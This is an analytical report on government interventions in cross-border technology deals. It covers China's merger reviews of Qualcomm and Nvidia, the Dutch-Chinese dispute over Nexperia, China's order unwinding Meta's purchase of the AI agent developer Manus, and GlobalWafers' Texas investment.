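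Autotalks is an Israeli company whose chips let cars exchange warnings with each other. Qualcomm agreed to buy it in May 2023, and China's market regulator, SAMR, called in the deal for review although it was below the notification thresholds. Qualcomm abandoned the purchase in March 2024, then completed a smaller, restructured version in June 2025 without notifying SAMR. SAMR opened an investigation into the purchase on 10 October 2025, less than two weeks after the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of companies already subject to them.

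SAMR's stated reason is stronger in the Qualcomm case than in the Nvidia case, because it had asked for a filing and Qualcomm closed its deal without filing. But SAMR waited four months to act, and chose to do so just before Trump and Xi met. In November 2025, after that meeting, the White House announced that China would end its investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain. Both cases therefore look like bargaining tools, whatever their legal merits.

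China has not clearly followed through on that announcement. As of early December 2026, SAMR had published no final decision on Nvidia (Stan, 2026, *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China's Mellanox approval*). Nvidia has had the right since April to ask SAMR to lift the Mellanox conditions, but it must follow them until SAMR agrees. In early 2026, Slaughter and May's *A look back at the Year of the Snake* listed the Autotalks investigation among those with little public detail about their status, and SAMR does not appear to have announced a result since.

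The Mellanox approval may also have affected where Nvidia develops technology. On 2 December 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, said that Nvidia had promised Beijing not to move "key technology back to the United States". He cited closed-door testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer. He didn't identify the technology or say whether the promise still applies, and Reuters could not determine whether the promise was one of the two secret conditions. Nvidia declined to comment. If Moolenaar is right, a Chinese merger review kept some of an American company's work abroad, most likely in Israel, where Mellanox was based.

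### SAMR's own reasons

SAMR approves most American deals quickly. *China Is Clearing More Global Deals* (Foster and Zhu, 2025) describes a simplified procedure that clears the vast majority of cases in the first phase, including those with an American buyer and target. Emch's *2025*, a review of that year's cases, counts four adverse decisions in 2023, one in 2024 and six in 2025. It attributes the earlier lull to instructions to be lenient with business after the pandemic, a reason unrelated to US policy.

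SAMR's conditions are fairly consistent. In grain, lithium and design software, it has mainly wanted companies to keep supplying Chinese customers on terms no worse than before. China depends on imports in many of these markets, so SAMR would have reason to ask for this even if relations with the United States were good.

In the chip industry, the fear of losing supply turned out to be justified. Chinese customers warned SAMR in 2024 that export controls might cut them off from Synopsys, and a year later Washington cut them off for about five weeks. A regulator that delays a deal because it expects such a ban is reacting to American policy, but to protect its own companies rather than to punish foreign ones. This is probably the best explanation for Kokusai. It explains NXP less well, since Xi offered to approve that deal without any new promise about supply, and it is hard to apply to Tower.

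Blocking a takeover only partly protects a country's access to the target's products, because the target's own government can also restrict exports. Since July 2023, Japan has required export licences for some advanced chipmaking equipment, including certain film-deposition machines, so Kokusai's Chinese customers now depend on Japanese officials to approve those exports.

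## Dutch control of Nexperia and China's export ban

Nexperia, the company that Britain forced to sell Newport Wafer Fab, made most of its wafers in Europe and packaged most of its chips in China. A dispute between governments interrupted this supply chain in the autumn of 2025. The Dutch economy minister took powers over the company on 30 September, and four days later China restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants.

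No takeover of Nexperia was pending when the Dutch government intervened. Its Chinese parent, Wingtech, had bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). The Netherlands had no general investment screening law then, and the law it introduced in 2023 applies only as far back as September 2020, when Wingtech already had control. The outcome still resembled a forced divestment, because Wingtech lost control of a company it had lawfully owned for years. China retaliated much more strongly than it had over Newport.

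### Two-cent chips

Nexperia makes transistors, diodes and simple logic chips, which switch currents and protect circuits in cars, phones and household electronics. According to IO+'s *Dutch cabinet seizes Nexperia over technological security fears*, it ships over 110 billion products a year and earns about $2.06 billion from them, which works out at just under two cents each.

Factories in Germany and Britain make most of Nexperia's wafers, and plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut them into chips, package them and test them. Before the dispute, about 70 percent of shipments came from the plant in Dongguan, in southern China, the head of the Chinese unit told Yicai (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026). Packaging a two-cent chip is profitable only at huge volume and very low cost, so the industry moved most of this work to Asia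 decades ago. Many of the electronics factories that use the chips are also in China.

Europe makes wafers that China turns into finished chips, and neither stage is useful without the other. The Dutch minister, Vincent Karremans, saw this mutual dependence as good because supplying wafers gives Europe some protection if China stops supplying finished chips.

### The order, the court and the export ban

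Nexperia had been talking to the Dutch economics ministry about security concerns since late 2023, on its own initiative. In December 2024, the United States put Wingtech on its Entity List. At a meeting on 12 June 2025, American officials warned that Nexperia might lose access to the American market if its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, stayed, according to minutes reported in Dutch News' *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (2025). Zhang also controlled Wingtech. On 29 September, the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries, including Nexperia.

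The next day, Karremans invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law for keeping essential goods available in an emergency, which no minister had ever used. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, activities or staff for a year, and let the minister stop or reverse decisions that might harm the company's European future. Ordinary production could continue.

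On 1 October some of Nexperia's directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, the Amsterdam court that deals with disputes over how companies are run, to investigate Zhang's management. Within days the court suspended him, appointed a temporary director with the casting vote, and put all but one of the shares under an independent administrator, which took away Wingtech's votes. Karremans gained a veto through a separate procedure, which headlines about a Dutch government "seizure" tend to confuse with the court case.

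On 4 October China imposed an export control on Nexperia's Chinese sites. Formally it only required a licence for deliveries, but it amounted to a ban for some weeks because customers didn't know how the licensing would work and applications took a long time. The Dutch public knew nothing about this until the Dutch order leaked on 12 October. A member of parliament from the Volt party later asked Karremans whether he had properly assessed how China might react, and why he had told parliament only on 14 October.

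The shortage reached carmakers within a month. Honda stopped its plant in Celaya, Mexico, in late October and cut output in the United States and Canada. It expected to build about 110,000 fewer cars and lose about 150 billion yen (roughly $1 billion) in operating profit. Bosch, the German parts maker, cut working hours at plants in Germany and Portugal.

On 1 November the United States and China announced that China would allow exports of Nexperia's chips again. This was part of a wider trade truce that followed a meeting between President Trump and President Xi, and the Netherlands had not negotiated it. The United States also suspended its rule on subsidiaries for a year. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November and called China's steps on supply "a show of goodwill", according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025).

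Karremans gave up fairly little with the suspension. He explained in his letter to parliament that day (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025) that the court's measures were still protecting the public interest and that Nexperia showed no sign of resuming the conduct that had worried him. He also still required the company to report any movement of equipment or knowledge between its sites. China's commerce ministry welcomed the suspension, but it and Wingtech now wanted the court's ruling reversed, as Saha (2025) reported in *Wingtech demands reinstated control of Nexperia*.

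### Three accounts of the same events

The Dutch government says that Zhang was moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company outside Nexperia that he largely owned. According to Karremans's November letter, there were also plans to close or drastically shrink the European factories and research sites once enough had moved. Karremans told parliament that without the order, European wafer production would soon have disappeared.

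The court has supported part of this account. On 11 February 2026 it ordered a full investigation and left the October measures in place. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* lists its reasons. Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest carelessly, and there were signs that Zhang had changed the strategy without consulting colleagues, stopped honouring agreements with the ministry, and restricted the powers of European managers whose dismissal he then announced. The court considers these grounds for doubt and has not yet found mismanagement. It also said that Karremans's order played no part in its decision, so the ruling does not settle whether he was right to issue it.

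Wingtech denies the allegations and says the Dutch have discriminated against a Chinese investor. According to Just Auto, it complained to the Dutch Supreme Court that judges had issued the first rulings "in a single day" without hearing its side. The complaint has some merit, although the later measures followed a hearing with all the parties. Wingtech also calls the treatment of its stake expropriation. Its subsidiary Yuching Holding still legally owns the shares, but Wingtech has lost the right to vote with them, which is a large part of what it paid billions for.

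The Chinese government says the Dutch state caused the supply crisis by interfering unlawfully in a company's internal affairs. The order of events partly fits this claim, because chips were being shipped until the Dutch acted. But China chose to stop the shipments, and Karremans's order let exports continue.

American pressure complicates the Dutch account too. In the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' first letter to parliament on the case (2025), sent in October, Karremans said he had acted without instructions from, or consultation with, any other country. That can be true even though his government knew Washington wanted Zhang replaced. American pressure may also help explain Zhang's conduct, since the court thought he had changed Nexperia's strategy because sanctions were coming. A Chinese owner who expects to lose Western customers and suppliers has good commercial reasons to build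 a separate operation in China.

### Two companies in late 2026

The Dutch and Chinese parts of Nexperia no longer work together. In late October 2025 headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying local managers had stopped paying on the agreed terms. The Chinese unit set up its own systems and signed contracts with Chinese wafer makers. Headquarters has since written off much of what it owned in China. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that the company lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries in the last quarter of 2025.

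Each side has sued in its home country. Wingtech sued in Dongguan in May 2026 for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of control, and in August the court there froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets. In November Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese Nexperia companies in Amsterdam for $2 billion, alleging that they had built a competing supply chain in breach of internal agreements. Wingtech rejects the claim, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).

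On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop interfering in Nexperia's business and to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan. Fines for disobeying can total €300 million. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no effect in China. It has also warned that anyone who helps breach the Dongguan court's orders may be liable under Chinese law, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

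This makes a settlement harder, because the officials appointed by the Dutch court are now looking for investors. In Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), Wingtech says the officials proposed a "Two Circles" structure, in which it would keep the Chinese companies and outsiders would take control of the rest. The officials say they are not seeking to divide the company or currently preparing to sell a majority stake. A Dutch court allows the talks, but a Chinese court forbids Nexperia to sell its intellectual property or assets, and an investor would have to weigh both. The Dutch and Chinese governments agreed in July to help the parties settle through consultations, but more lawsuits have been filed since.

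### The size of the retaliation

China's restriction and the Dutch headquarters' decision to withhold wafers did different kinds of damage.

| | China's export restriction | Headquarters' wafer stop |
|---|---|---|
| Began | 4 October 2025 | Late October 2025 |
| Covered | Exports from all Nexperia sites in China | Wafers for the Chinese plants |
| Eased | From early November 2025 | Still in force in August 2026 |
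| Replacement | More packaging in Malaysia, the Philippines and at outside firms | Chinese wafer makers |

If 70 percent of 110 billion products came from Dongguan, the restriction applied to at most 77 billion chips a year, or about 1.5 billion a week. The true figure was lower because some of those chips went to customers inside China. The truce was announced 28 days after 4 October, and the Dutch government suspended its order 46 days after that date. Nobody has published a full count of the factories that stopped or slowed because they lacked chips.

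The wafer stop lasted far longer. In August 2026 the Chinese unit announced that it had rebuilt its supply "after 330 days", though that count starts around the date of the Dutch order, several weeks before the wafers stopped. Its chief executive, John Chang, said nearly all its chip production was now local and it had shipped more than 40 billion chips in eleven months (Ren, 2026, *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp*). At the old rate, Dongguan would have shipped about 70 billion. If the figures are comparable, the unit had kept a little over half of its former volume, which is an achievement but less than the full recovery that "We are back!" suggests.

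The European side has also shrunk. Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026) reports that Nexperia's revenue was $389 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 9.3 percent from the previous quarter. The quarterly average for 2025 was about $510 million.

Wingtech's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 fell 93 percent, from about 30 billion yuan a year earlier to 2.1 billion. Losing Nexperia, which brings in roughly 14 billion yuan in a full year, can explain only about a third of that drop. Wingtech had also been selling its business of assembling phones and laptops for other brands. The swing from a profit of 1.5 billion yuan to a loss of 623 million is probably a better guide to what losing Nexperia cost.

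China conceded by releasing the chips, and the Netherlands by suspending an order whose main purpose the court was already serving. Wingtech, for which China had presumably acted, got nothing back.

China's export ban is a much clearer case of retaliation than any of the merger reviews, judged by its timing, its stated reason, the views of other regulators and its use in bargaining. China acted four days after the Dutch order and against a single company. It complained of Dutch interference, and Karremans objected that it had shown no clear security grounds, which export controls are meant to address. No other government had found a danger in exporting two-cent chips. China then eased the restriction in a deal with the United States that also covered tariffs. The target of the retaliation is less certain, because the American rule on subsidiaries came out one day before the Dutch order. Beijing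 may have been responding to Washington as much as to The Hague.

### What made the ban effective

China's leverage came from how long customers would need to find another source. A carmaker has to test and approve even a cheap part before using it, and it holds limited stocks. In a hypothetical case, a carmaker has four weeks of chips in stock and needs 26 weeks to approve a different supplier's part, so a ban leaves it short for 22 weeks. If it has already approved the same part from a plant in Malaysia, and that plant needs six weeks to raise output, the shortage lasts two weeks. The chip's price doesn't affect either calculation, but carmakers are unlikely to pay for a backup supply of a part that costs two cents.

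A government can therefore retaliate strongly when its territory hosts a production step that others can't replace quickly, even if that step doesn't require advanced technology. Europe had the wafer factories, which are harder to build than packaging plants, but several Chinese manufacturers could supply wafers for simple chips. Dongguan's packaging capacity was harder to replace at short notice, and carmakers on three continents were waiting for its chips.

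A government that hosts a step in chip production won't necessarily use it as leverage. Nexperia's chips were already being packaged in Dongguan when Britain ordered the company to sell its Newport factory in 2022, and China didn't restrict their export. The British order covered one factory, whereas the Dutch measures took the whole company out of Wingtech's control. By 2025 China and the United States were also routinely using export controls against each other.

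This kind of leverage weakens with use. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines, and in September 2026 it agreed with the Indian company Tata Electronics to make, package and test chips together, according to *Nexperia bouwt nieuwe productieketen op in India* (van der Ceelen, 2026). Dongguan has switched from 8-inch wafers to 12-inch Chinese ones. A second Chinese export ban would hurt European carmakers less than the first did, and another wafer stop would hardly affect Dongguan. Karremans has so far kept the European factories from moving, but the mutual dependence he wanted to preserve between the two ends of the company is disappearing.

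## China's order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus

In April 2026 China ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a developer of AI agents. Meta had bought the company four months earlier and had already begun to merge it into its own business, so the case tests how much a government can recover after an AI deal has closed.

### Software that runs on other companies' models

Manus is an AI agent, which carries out a task in several steps instead of only answering a question. If a user asks for a market study, it plans the work, searches the web, writes and runs code, and returns a finished document. Manus makes the software around the AI model, often called a harness, which divides up a task and controls which tools the model can use. It doesn't build the model that does the reasoning. It launched in March 2025 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and open-source tools, according to The Decoder's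 *Meta buys its way into the AI agent race*.

Meta was therefore buying a team, a product and its customers. By December 2025 Manus had 105 employees and said its subscriptions were bringing in over $100 million a year. The Decoder noted that Meta had little to offer in the agent market at the time. The two companies agreed the sale in about ten days, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Buy Manus, an AI Startup With Chinese Roots* (2025).

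### From Beijing to Singapore

The Chinese entrepreneur Xiao Hong and his colleagues built the early version of Manus at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, founded in April 2022. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an article by a Chinese disputes lawyer, describes what happened next. The founders set up a Singapore company around 2023, before Manus existed as a product. In spring 2025, soon after the launch, the Silicon Valley venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round and one of its partners joined the board. By summer, the headquarters and most of the core team had moved to Singapore. Manus's parent reportedly cut all its remaining jobs in China in July, according to The Star's *Manus AI’s ‘de-China’ playbook is a trap* (2025).

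American rules gave Manus a strong reason to move to Singapore. Since January 2025 the United States has prohibited some American investments in Chinese AI companies and required investors to report others. *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, *Fortune*, 2026) mentions a report that the US Treasury was looking into Benchmark's investment in Manus, made before the move. It adds that a Singapore address could have helped Manus get advanced Nvidia chips, which American export controls deny to Chinese companies. Access to chips was probably the lesser reason, since Manus didn't train large models of its own.

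According to Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026), this pressure reaches startups through their investors. Pension funds and other institutions that invest in American venture funds ask the managers about their exposure to China, and the managers then write conditions into their contracts with Chinese-founded startups. These may require a startup to move its key staff abroad and close its Chinese offices, or to buy back the investors' shares if a regulator acts against it. They may also require it to stop serving Chinese customers by blocking Chinese internet addresses, removing the Chinese-language version and refusing local payments.

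These steps help persuade American officials that the company is no longer Chinese, but Chinese officials can read them as evidence that Chinese technology is being taken out of the country. The practice, nicknamed "Singapore-washing", had a poor record even before Manus. TikTok put its international headquarters in Singapore and still faced a ban in the United States, as Gordon points out. The fashion retailer Shein became a Singaporean company to prepare for a New York listing that hasn't happened.

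### Eight months under Meta

Manus announced on 29 December 2025 that it was joining Meta. Press estimates of the price range from $2 billion to $2.5 billion, but the companies have never published a figure. Meta said there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests" in Manus, according to AP's *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025).

Ten days later, on 8 January, China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether the purchase complied with the rules on export controls, technology transfer, data and outbound investment. In March Chinese officials restricted the movements of two Manus executives. The Financial Times reported that China had barred two co-founders from leaving the country, but the Wall Street Journal reported that they had been advised not to leave for the time being, without a formal exit ban. The commerce ministry said on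 2 April that it was not aware of the matter.

On 27 April the office for security review of foreign investment, which the NDRC hosts, prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. AP's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) called the order unexpected. Meta replied that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law" and that it anticipated "an appropriate resolution to the inquiry".

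Meta began to separate the two businesses in June. Citing Bloomberg, Stan (2026) reports in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that from the start of the month Manus staff could no longer use Meta's internal data systems, and Meta employees could no longer use Manus for internal projects. In a memo, Meta told its employees to move existing work to its own systems because it was "sunsetting" Manus.

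On 11 August Manus told its users that it would soon be independent again, and on 1 September it announced that it was, with its founding team still in charge.

### Who paid Meta back

China's order didn't say who should buy the shares or at what price. The founders first tried to raise $1 billion for a buyback, Stan reports. By July the Chinese technology group Tencent was in talks to become a major shareholder, together with two of Manus's early investors, ZhenFund and HSG (also known as HongShan, formerly the Chinese arm of the American firm Sequoia). They were discussing at least $2 billion, according to China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through* (2026).

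The best account of the outcome, Caixin's Chinese article *Manus resumes operating as an independent company* (2026), reports that Tencent, ZhenFund, HSG and other main pre-sale shareholders bought the shares back from Meta for $2 billion. The figure comes from one unnamed person close to Manus, but it is consistent with the July reports and with most estimates of what Meta paid.

Meta had paid the buyers for the same shares only months earlier. Tencent and HSG already had their part of the money when the order came, so some of the $2 billion was Meta's own money being returned. Benchmark and the founders had presumably sold shares to Meta too. Unless they also returned their proceeds, the Chinese investors must have spent more than they had received.

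On 8 October Manus announced a funding round of more than $500 million. The private equity firm Boyu Capital and the venture firm IDG Capital led it, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund invested again, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. Manus didn't disclose its valuation, but Deutscher (2026), in *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*, cites a September Bloomberg report that investors expected it to be $4 billion.

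If the $4 billion valuation includes the new money, Manus was worth about $3.5 billion before the round, and the new shares make up about 12.5 percent of the company. The investors who paid Meta $2 billion would then have made a paper gain of 75 percent in roughly two months. The forced sale evidently didn't deter Chinese investors.

Manus hasn't published a list of its shareholders. The investors named in the buyback and in the October round are all Chinese firms, and Benchmark is not among them, so Manus probably has no American investors left. It is also unclear which company is the parent. *Manus completes new funding round* (2026), a short Chinese report in National Business Daily, names it as Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, but in May Morgan Lewis had written that the original Chinese company no longer existed. If the newspaper is right, China could easily claim authority over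 Manus's next sale, because the parent is in Beijing.

### How the review reached a Singapore company

Chinese security reviews cover foreign investment in China, but in this case an American company had bought a Singaporean one. The order didn't explain how the deal fell under such a review, but it referred to the acquisition of the Manus "project" rather than naming any company.

The Chambers article reconstructs the office's likely reasoning from the statutes. The Foreign Investment Law and the security review rules both cover investments that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly". Engineers at the Beijing company had developed the early version of Manus, and Xiao still held 28 percent of that company in early 2025. The office could therefore treat Manus as one continuing project that began in Beijing and moved to Singapore, and treat Meta's purchase as an indirect purchase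 of the Beijing business.

China's claim over Manus is broader than the American claim over Aixtron, which still had an American subsidiary at the time of the sale. Manus appears to have had few or no staff in China when Meta bought it, so China relied on where people had done the work in the past. The order leaves open how much past work is enough and whether it counts for less over time. The same reasoning might cover a startup whose founders wrote its first prototype at a Beijing university, and the Chinese courts can't settle the question because nobody can appeal a security review decision there.

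China had other laws it might have used, but none suited its purpose as well. Lawyers disagree about whether its export controls covered Manus's technology. Zhou thinks the sale raised serious export-control concerns, but Morgan Lewis notes that the official list of restricted technologies has no entry for AI agents or large language models. According to Chambers, the nearest entry covers AI interfaces only if they are designed specifically for Chinese or for minority languages in China. Export controls also don't allow the government to reverse a change of ownership. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) adds that a merger review would have taken a long time and required the government to provide evidence of harm to competition and publish its reasons.

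The law firm O'Melveny calls the order the first to undo a completed deal under the rules that took effect in 2021, and another firm, Morgan Lewis, calls it the first publicly confirmed use of the review to unwind a cross-border AI deal. Zhou says only that it is "likely" the first publicly reported prohibition in the AI sector. It is probably also the first published prohibition in any sector since 2021. But the office doesn't have to publish its decisions, so there may have been earlier ones that only the parties know about.

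An order like this works abroad only if the government can pressure the people who must obey it. Morgan Lewis lists the founders' families in China and the buyer's business there as possible sources of pressure. Two of the founders were apparently in China when the order came. Meta's social networks are blocked there, but in 2024 it earned about $18 billion from Chinese companies that advertise to customers abroad, roughly nine times what it paid for Manus. A buyer without Chinese revenue might have ignored the order if the founders had settled elsewhere.

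### What Meta could give back

Meta owned Manus for eight months but had open access to it for only about five, until the June separation. More than four weeks of that access came after China's order. While it had access, Meta gave Manus some of its own tools and data and began putting Manus's agent technology into its products, according to eWeek's *Manus Separates From Meta as $2 Billion AI Deal Falls Apart*. Manus employees had joined Meta's AI team.

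| What Meta had | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| The shares | Earlier shareholders reportedly bought them back |
| The team | The founders lead the independent company |
| User data | Some data created from 29 December 2025 onwards was due for deletion in August 2026 |
| Access to Manus's tools | Meta employees stopped using them for internal projects in June |
| Knowledge of how the agent works | No public account of any attempt to recover it |

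Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026) says the data deletion applied only to certain users, to comply with "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions", which the company didn't name. Those users could save a copy beforehand and restore it to the independent Manus two days later. The procedure separated customers' files from the period of Meta's ownership, but it couldn't affect what Meta's engineers had learned about the software.

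The most important knowledge was probably practical. An engineer who had worked with the Manus team would know how it broke up long tasks, which approaches had failed, and how it controlled the cost of running other companies' models. These lessons don't take long to learn, and a court or regulator would find it almost impossible to show that someone was using them.

They also go out of date quickly. By October the company had released Manus 2.0 with a new harness. It says the harness uses 23.2 percent fewer tokens, the units of text that models process and providers bill for, on some tasks. It also promises speeds more than 28 percent higher, Deutscher reports. What Meta learned about the old harness in the spring of 2026 may therefore have been worth less by the autumn. At Dynex, by contrast, the Chinese parent learned production methods that stayed useful for years.

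China's order might also have given a Chinese-owned company some insight into Meta, which the sale alone would not have done. Manus's staff spent five months at Meta, one of the largest American AI developers, and then returned to a company with Chinese owners. There is no public evidence that they took anything of value with them.

China kept a company that would otherwise have belonged to Meta, and Manus now plans to hire both in China and abroad, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026). But Manus may now have more trouble getting the best models. Anthropic announced in September 2025 that it would stop selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, a rule that could now apply to Manus. If Manus has to rely on Chinese models, the Chinese AI industry would benefit, but Manus might lose some of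 its foreign customers.

### Meta's own agent

On 8 September 2026, a week after Manus became independent, Meta launched a personal agent called Muse. It can send emails, book travel, fill in forms and work on longer projects on its own. Each user's agent runs on a separate virtual computer with its own browser (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Muse was available only in the United States at first.

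Apart from the timing, there is little evidence that Meta built Muse out of what it had learned from Manus, or that losing Manus forced it to build Muse. Meta's *Introducing Muse* stresses that the company built the agent "from the ground up". The title of Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) suggests that the project was older than the unwinding. Deutscher writes that Meta stepped up its own agent work after the Manus deal fell apart and that this effort produced Muse, but she cites no statement from Meta saying so. Muse's virtual computer isn't useful evidence either, because many agents use one.

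Meta launched Muse 134 days after China's order. That is a short time to build such a product, even with Meta's resources, so some of the work had probably begun earlier. Meta could have started Muse before it bought Manus, then sped it up when it lost Manus.

Whatever its origins, Muse shows that the order didn't keep Meta out of the agent business. Owning Manus might have got Meta there some months sooner and given it paying business customers. If China aimed to stop an American rival from making agents, the order was unlikely to work, because large AI companies can develop the technology themselves.

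### Other Chinese-founded companies

China may have cared less about Manus's software than about the example the company set. Gordon suggests that Manus may not have been particularly strategic, but that it had very openly tried to stop being Chinese. The Internet Governance Project's *Identity Engineering* (2026) made a similar point in January, before the order. If the sale had gone through, other founders could have used Chinese talent and public support to build a product and then sold it to an American company.

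Proposed limits on foreign investment followed the same logic. Shortly before the order, Bloomberg reported that Beijing was considering rules requiring Chinese AI companies to get approval before seeking American investment. Gordon, who cites the report, adds that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, and ByteDance, TikTok's parent, had received warnings. The report described a plan and doesn't show that either company had turned down American money.

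China has also made it harder to hold a Chinese business through an offshore company, a "red chip" structure that founders have long used to raise dollars and list shares abroad. The securities regulator has been tightening its treatment of these structures and pushing companies to list at home, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground*. In early June the government issued new rules on outbound investment, which Caixin discussed as a way to manage the spread of technology from industries where China is strong.

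State-linked commentators tried to reassure companies. *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account associated with the state broadcaster, said that the decision was not a ban on AI companies going abroad and that the problem was the sale of the whole of Manus to foreigners. That offers some reassurance to founders who want to sell products abroad, but not to those who hope to sell their companies to foreign buyers.

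Lawyers now advise buyers to ask the NDRC for clearance before they close. Morgan Lewis puts the longest possible review at about 150 working days, or roughly seven months. Meta and Manus agreed their deal in about ten days. Few buyers of an AI startup would want to wait that long while competitors release new products, so the review may deter some even when it would end in approval. Morgan Lewis suggests licensing the technology or setting up a joint venture instead. Licences can transfer as much know-how as a purchase, as Imagination's Chinese customers showed, and China may try to control them next.

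The Chambers article predicts that the order will warn people who build a company with Chinese engineers, data and infrastructure that they can't simply sell it off, which should keep more of them in China. Gordon thinks founders may instead start their companies abroad. Staying in China means giving up American money and chips, and moving later risks an order like the one against Manus.

Both could be right, because the order mainly hurts founders who would have built a product in China and moved once it succeeded. They must now decide at the start whether to leave. Someone who already works or studies abroad can incorporate cheaply in Singapore or California and has good reason to do so early. A team in Beijing or Wuhan would have to give up cheap engineers and local contacts before it knew whether its idea worked, and most such teams will probably stay. Manus's October round also makes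 staying look more attractive, because it showed that Chinese investors would pay about twice Meta's price, at least for a famous company with large revenue from abroad.

If that is how founders respond, China would keep more of its ordinary startups and lose more of the people with the best opportunities elsewhere. No good figures exist yet on where Chinese founders have registered new AI companies since April. Any change will also be hard to attribute to the order, because American rules were already pushing some founders abroad.

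### Whether the order answered American rules

Meta's purchase of Manus is a more obvious trigger for China's order than Washington's limits on American investment in Chinese AI, though the order could have been retaliation for those limits. The signs that helped with the merger reviews (timing, stated reasons, the views of other regulators and bargaining) don't support retaliation very well. The American investment rules took effect nearly 16 months before the order, whereas China's commerce ministry announced its assessment ten days after Manus announced the sale.

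As far as anyone outside the talks can tell, China also did not use the order as a bargaining chip. President Trump was in Beijing on 14 May, 17 days after the decision, which would have been a natural moment to offer relief, as China had done over Nexperia's chips the previous November. Instead, Meta went ahead with the separation in June. China published no reason for the order, which leaves some room for doubt, and O'Melveny thinks the timing, amid the wider contest over AI, was "hardly accidental".

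The order would also have been an odd way to retaliate, since it had much the same effect as the American rules meant to keep American money and expertise out of Chinese AI. China removed an American owner, and apparently an American venture fund, from a Chinese-founded AI company and replaced them with Chinese investors. Officials in Washington who had worried about Benchmark's investment got roughly what they wanted, though they would presumably have preferred Meta to keep the engineers.

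American policy contributed indirectly to the dispute. The investment rules encouraged Manus to leave China, which made the sale to Meta possible, and China then acted against both the move and the sale. The order may make the American rules stricter in practice. Previously, a company that had moved to Singapore could argue that it was no longer Chinese, so American funds could invest without reporting to the Treasury. Morgan Lewis warns that China's success in forcing Meta to undo the purchase gives American regulators a reason to reject that argument. Both governments could then still treat a startup as Chinese after it moves abroad to attract American investors.

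## Where buyers and investment went instead

American rules had pushed Manus to Singapore before China stopped its sale, so screening can lead a company to relocate even when no government has blocked a deal. After a block, the buyer may invest in another country or move its legal home, and the target may find another owner. All three have happened in the chip industry, though the block wasn't always the cause.

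### GlobalWafers in Texas

Chipmakers start with blank silicon wafers, which they buy from a handful of specialists, including GlobalWafers of Taiwan and Siltronic of Munich. In December 2020 GlobalWafers agreed to buy Siltronic, eventually offering €145 a share, or €4.35 billion. Together they would have been the second-largest maker of 300-millimetre wafers, the size that advanced chip factories use.

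GlobalWafers' purchase of Siltronic needed clearance from the German economy ministry by 31 January 2022, and the ministry let the deadline pass. The ministry said it had not had time to review China's antitrust approval, which had come ten days earlier (Burger and Rinke, 2022, *GlobalWafers' Siltronic deal fails as Germany misses deadline*). Germany had some reason to read that approval closely, since China often attaches conditions about supplying Chinese customers. But the ministry had known about the deal for more than a year. CHEManager's *Wacker's Siltronic Deal with GlobalWafers Off* (2022) reports that the companies had offered the government special voting rights, among other concessions. GlobalWafers' chief executive, Doris Hsu, said "Everyone is guessing" when reporters asked whether protectionism had played a part.

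GlobalWafers paid Siltronic a €50 million termination fee. Within a week it said it would put the purchase money into expansion instead, with capital spending of T$100 billion ($3.6 billion) between 2022 and 2024, according to Reuters' *GlobalWafers says funds for failed Siltronic take over to go into capacity*. In June 2022 it picked Sherman, Texas, for a $5 billion wafer factory, ahead of sites in Ohio and South Korea (Dallas Innovates' *Sherman Picked for New $5B Silicon Wafer Plant*). The company called the factory the first new silicon wafer plant in the United States in over two decades, in an announcement reproduced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *GlobalWafers Selects Sherman, Texas for New Semiconductor Silicon Wafer Site*.

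The factory opened in May 2025. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that GlobalWafers then promised another $4 billion, which would bring its American investment to $7.5 billion. In July 2026 GlobalWafers (2026) announced that Micron planned to provide $500 million in financing and sign a ten-year supply agreement.

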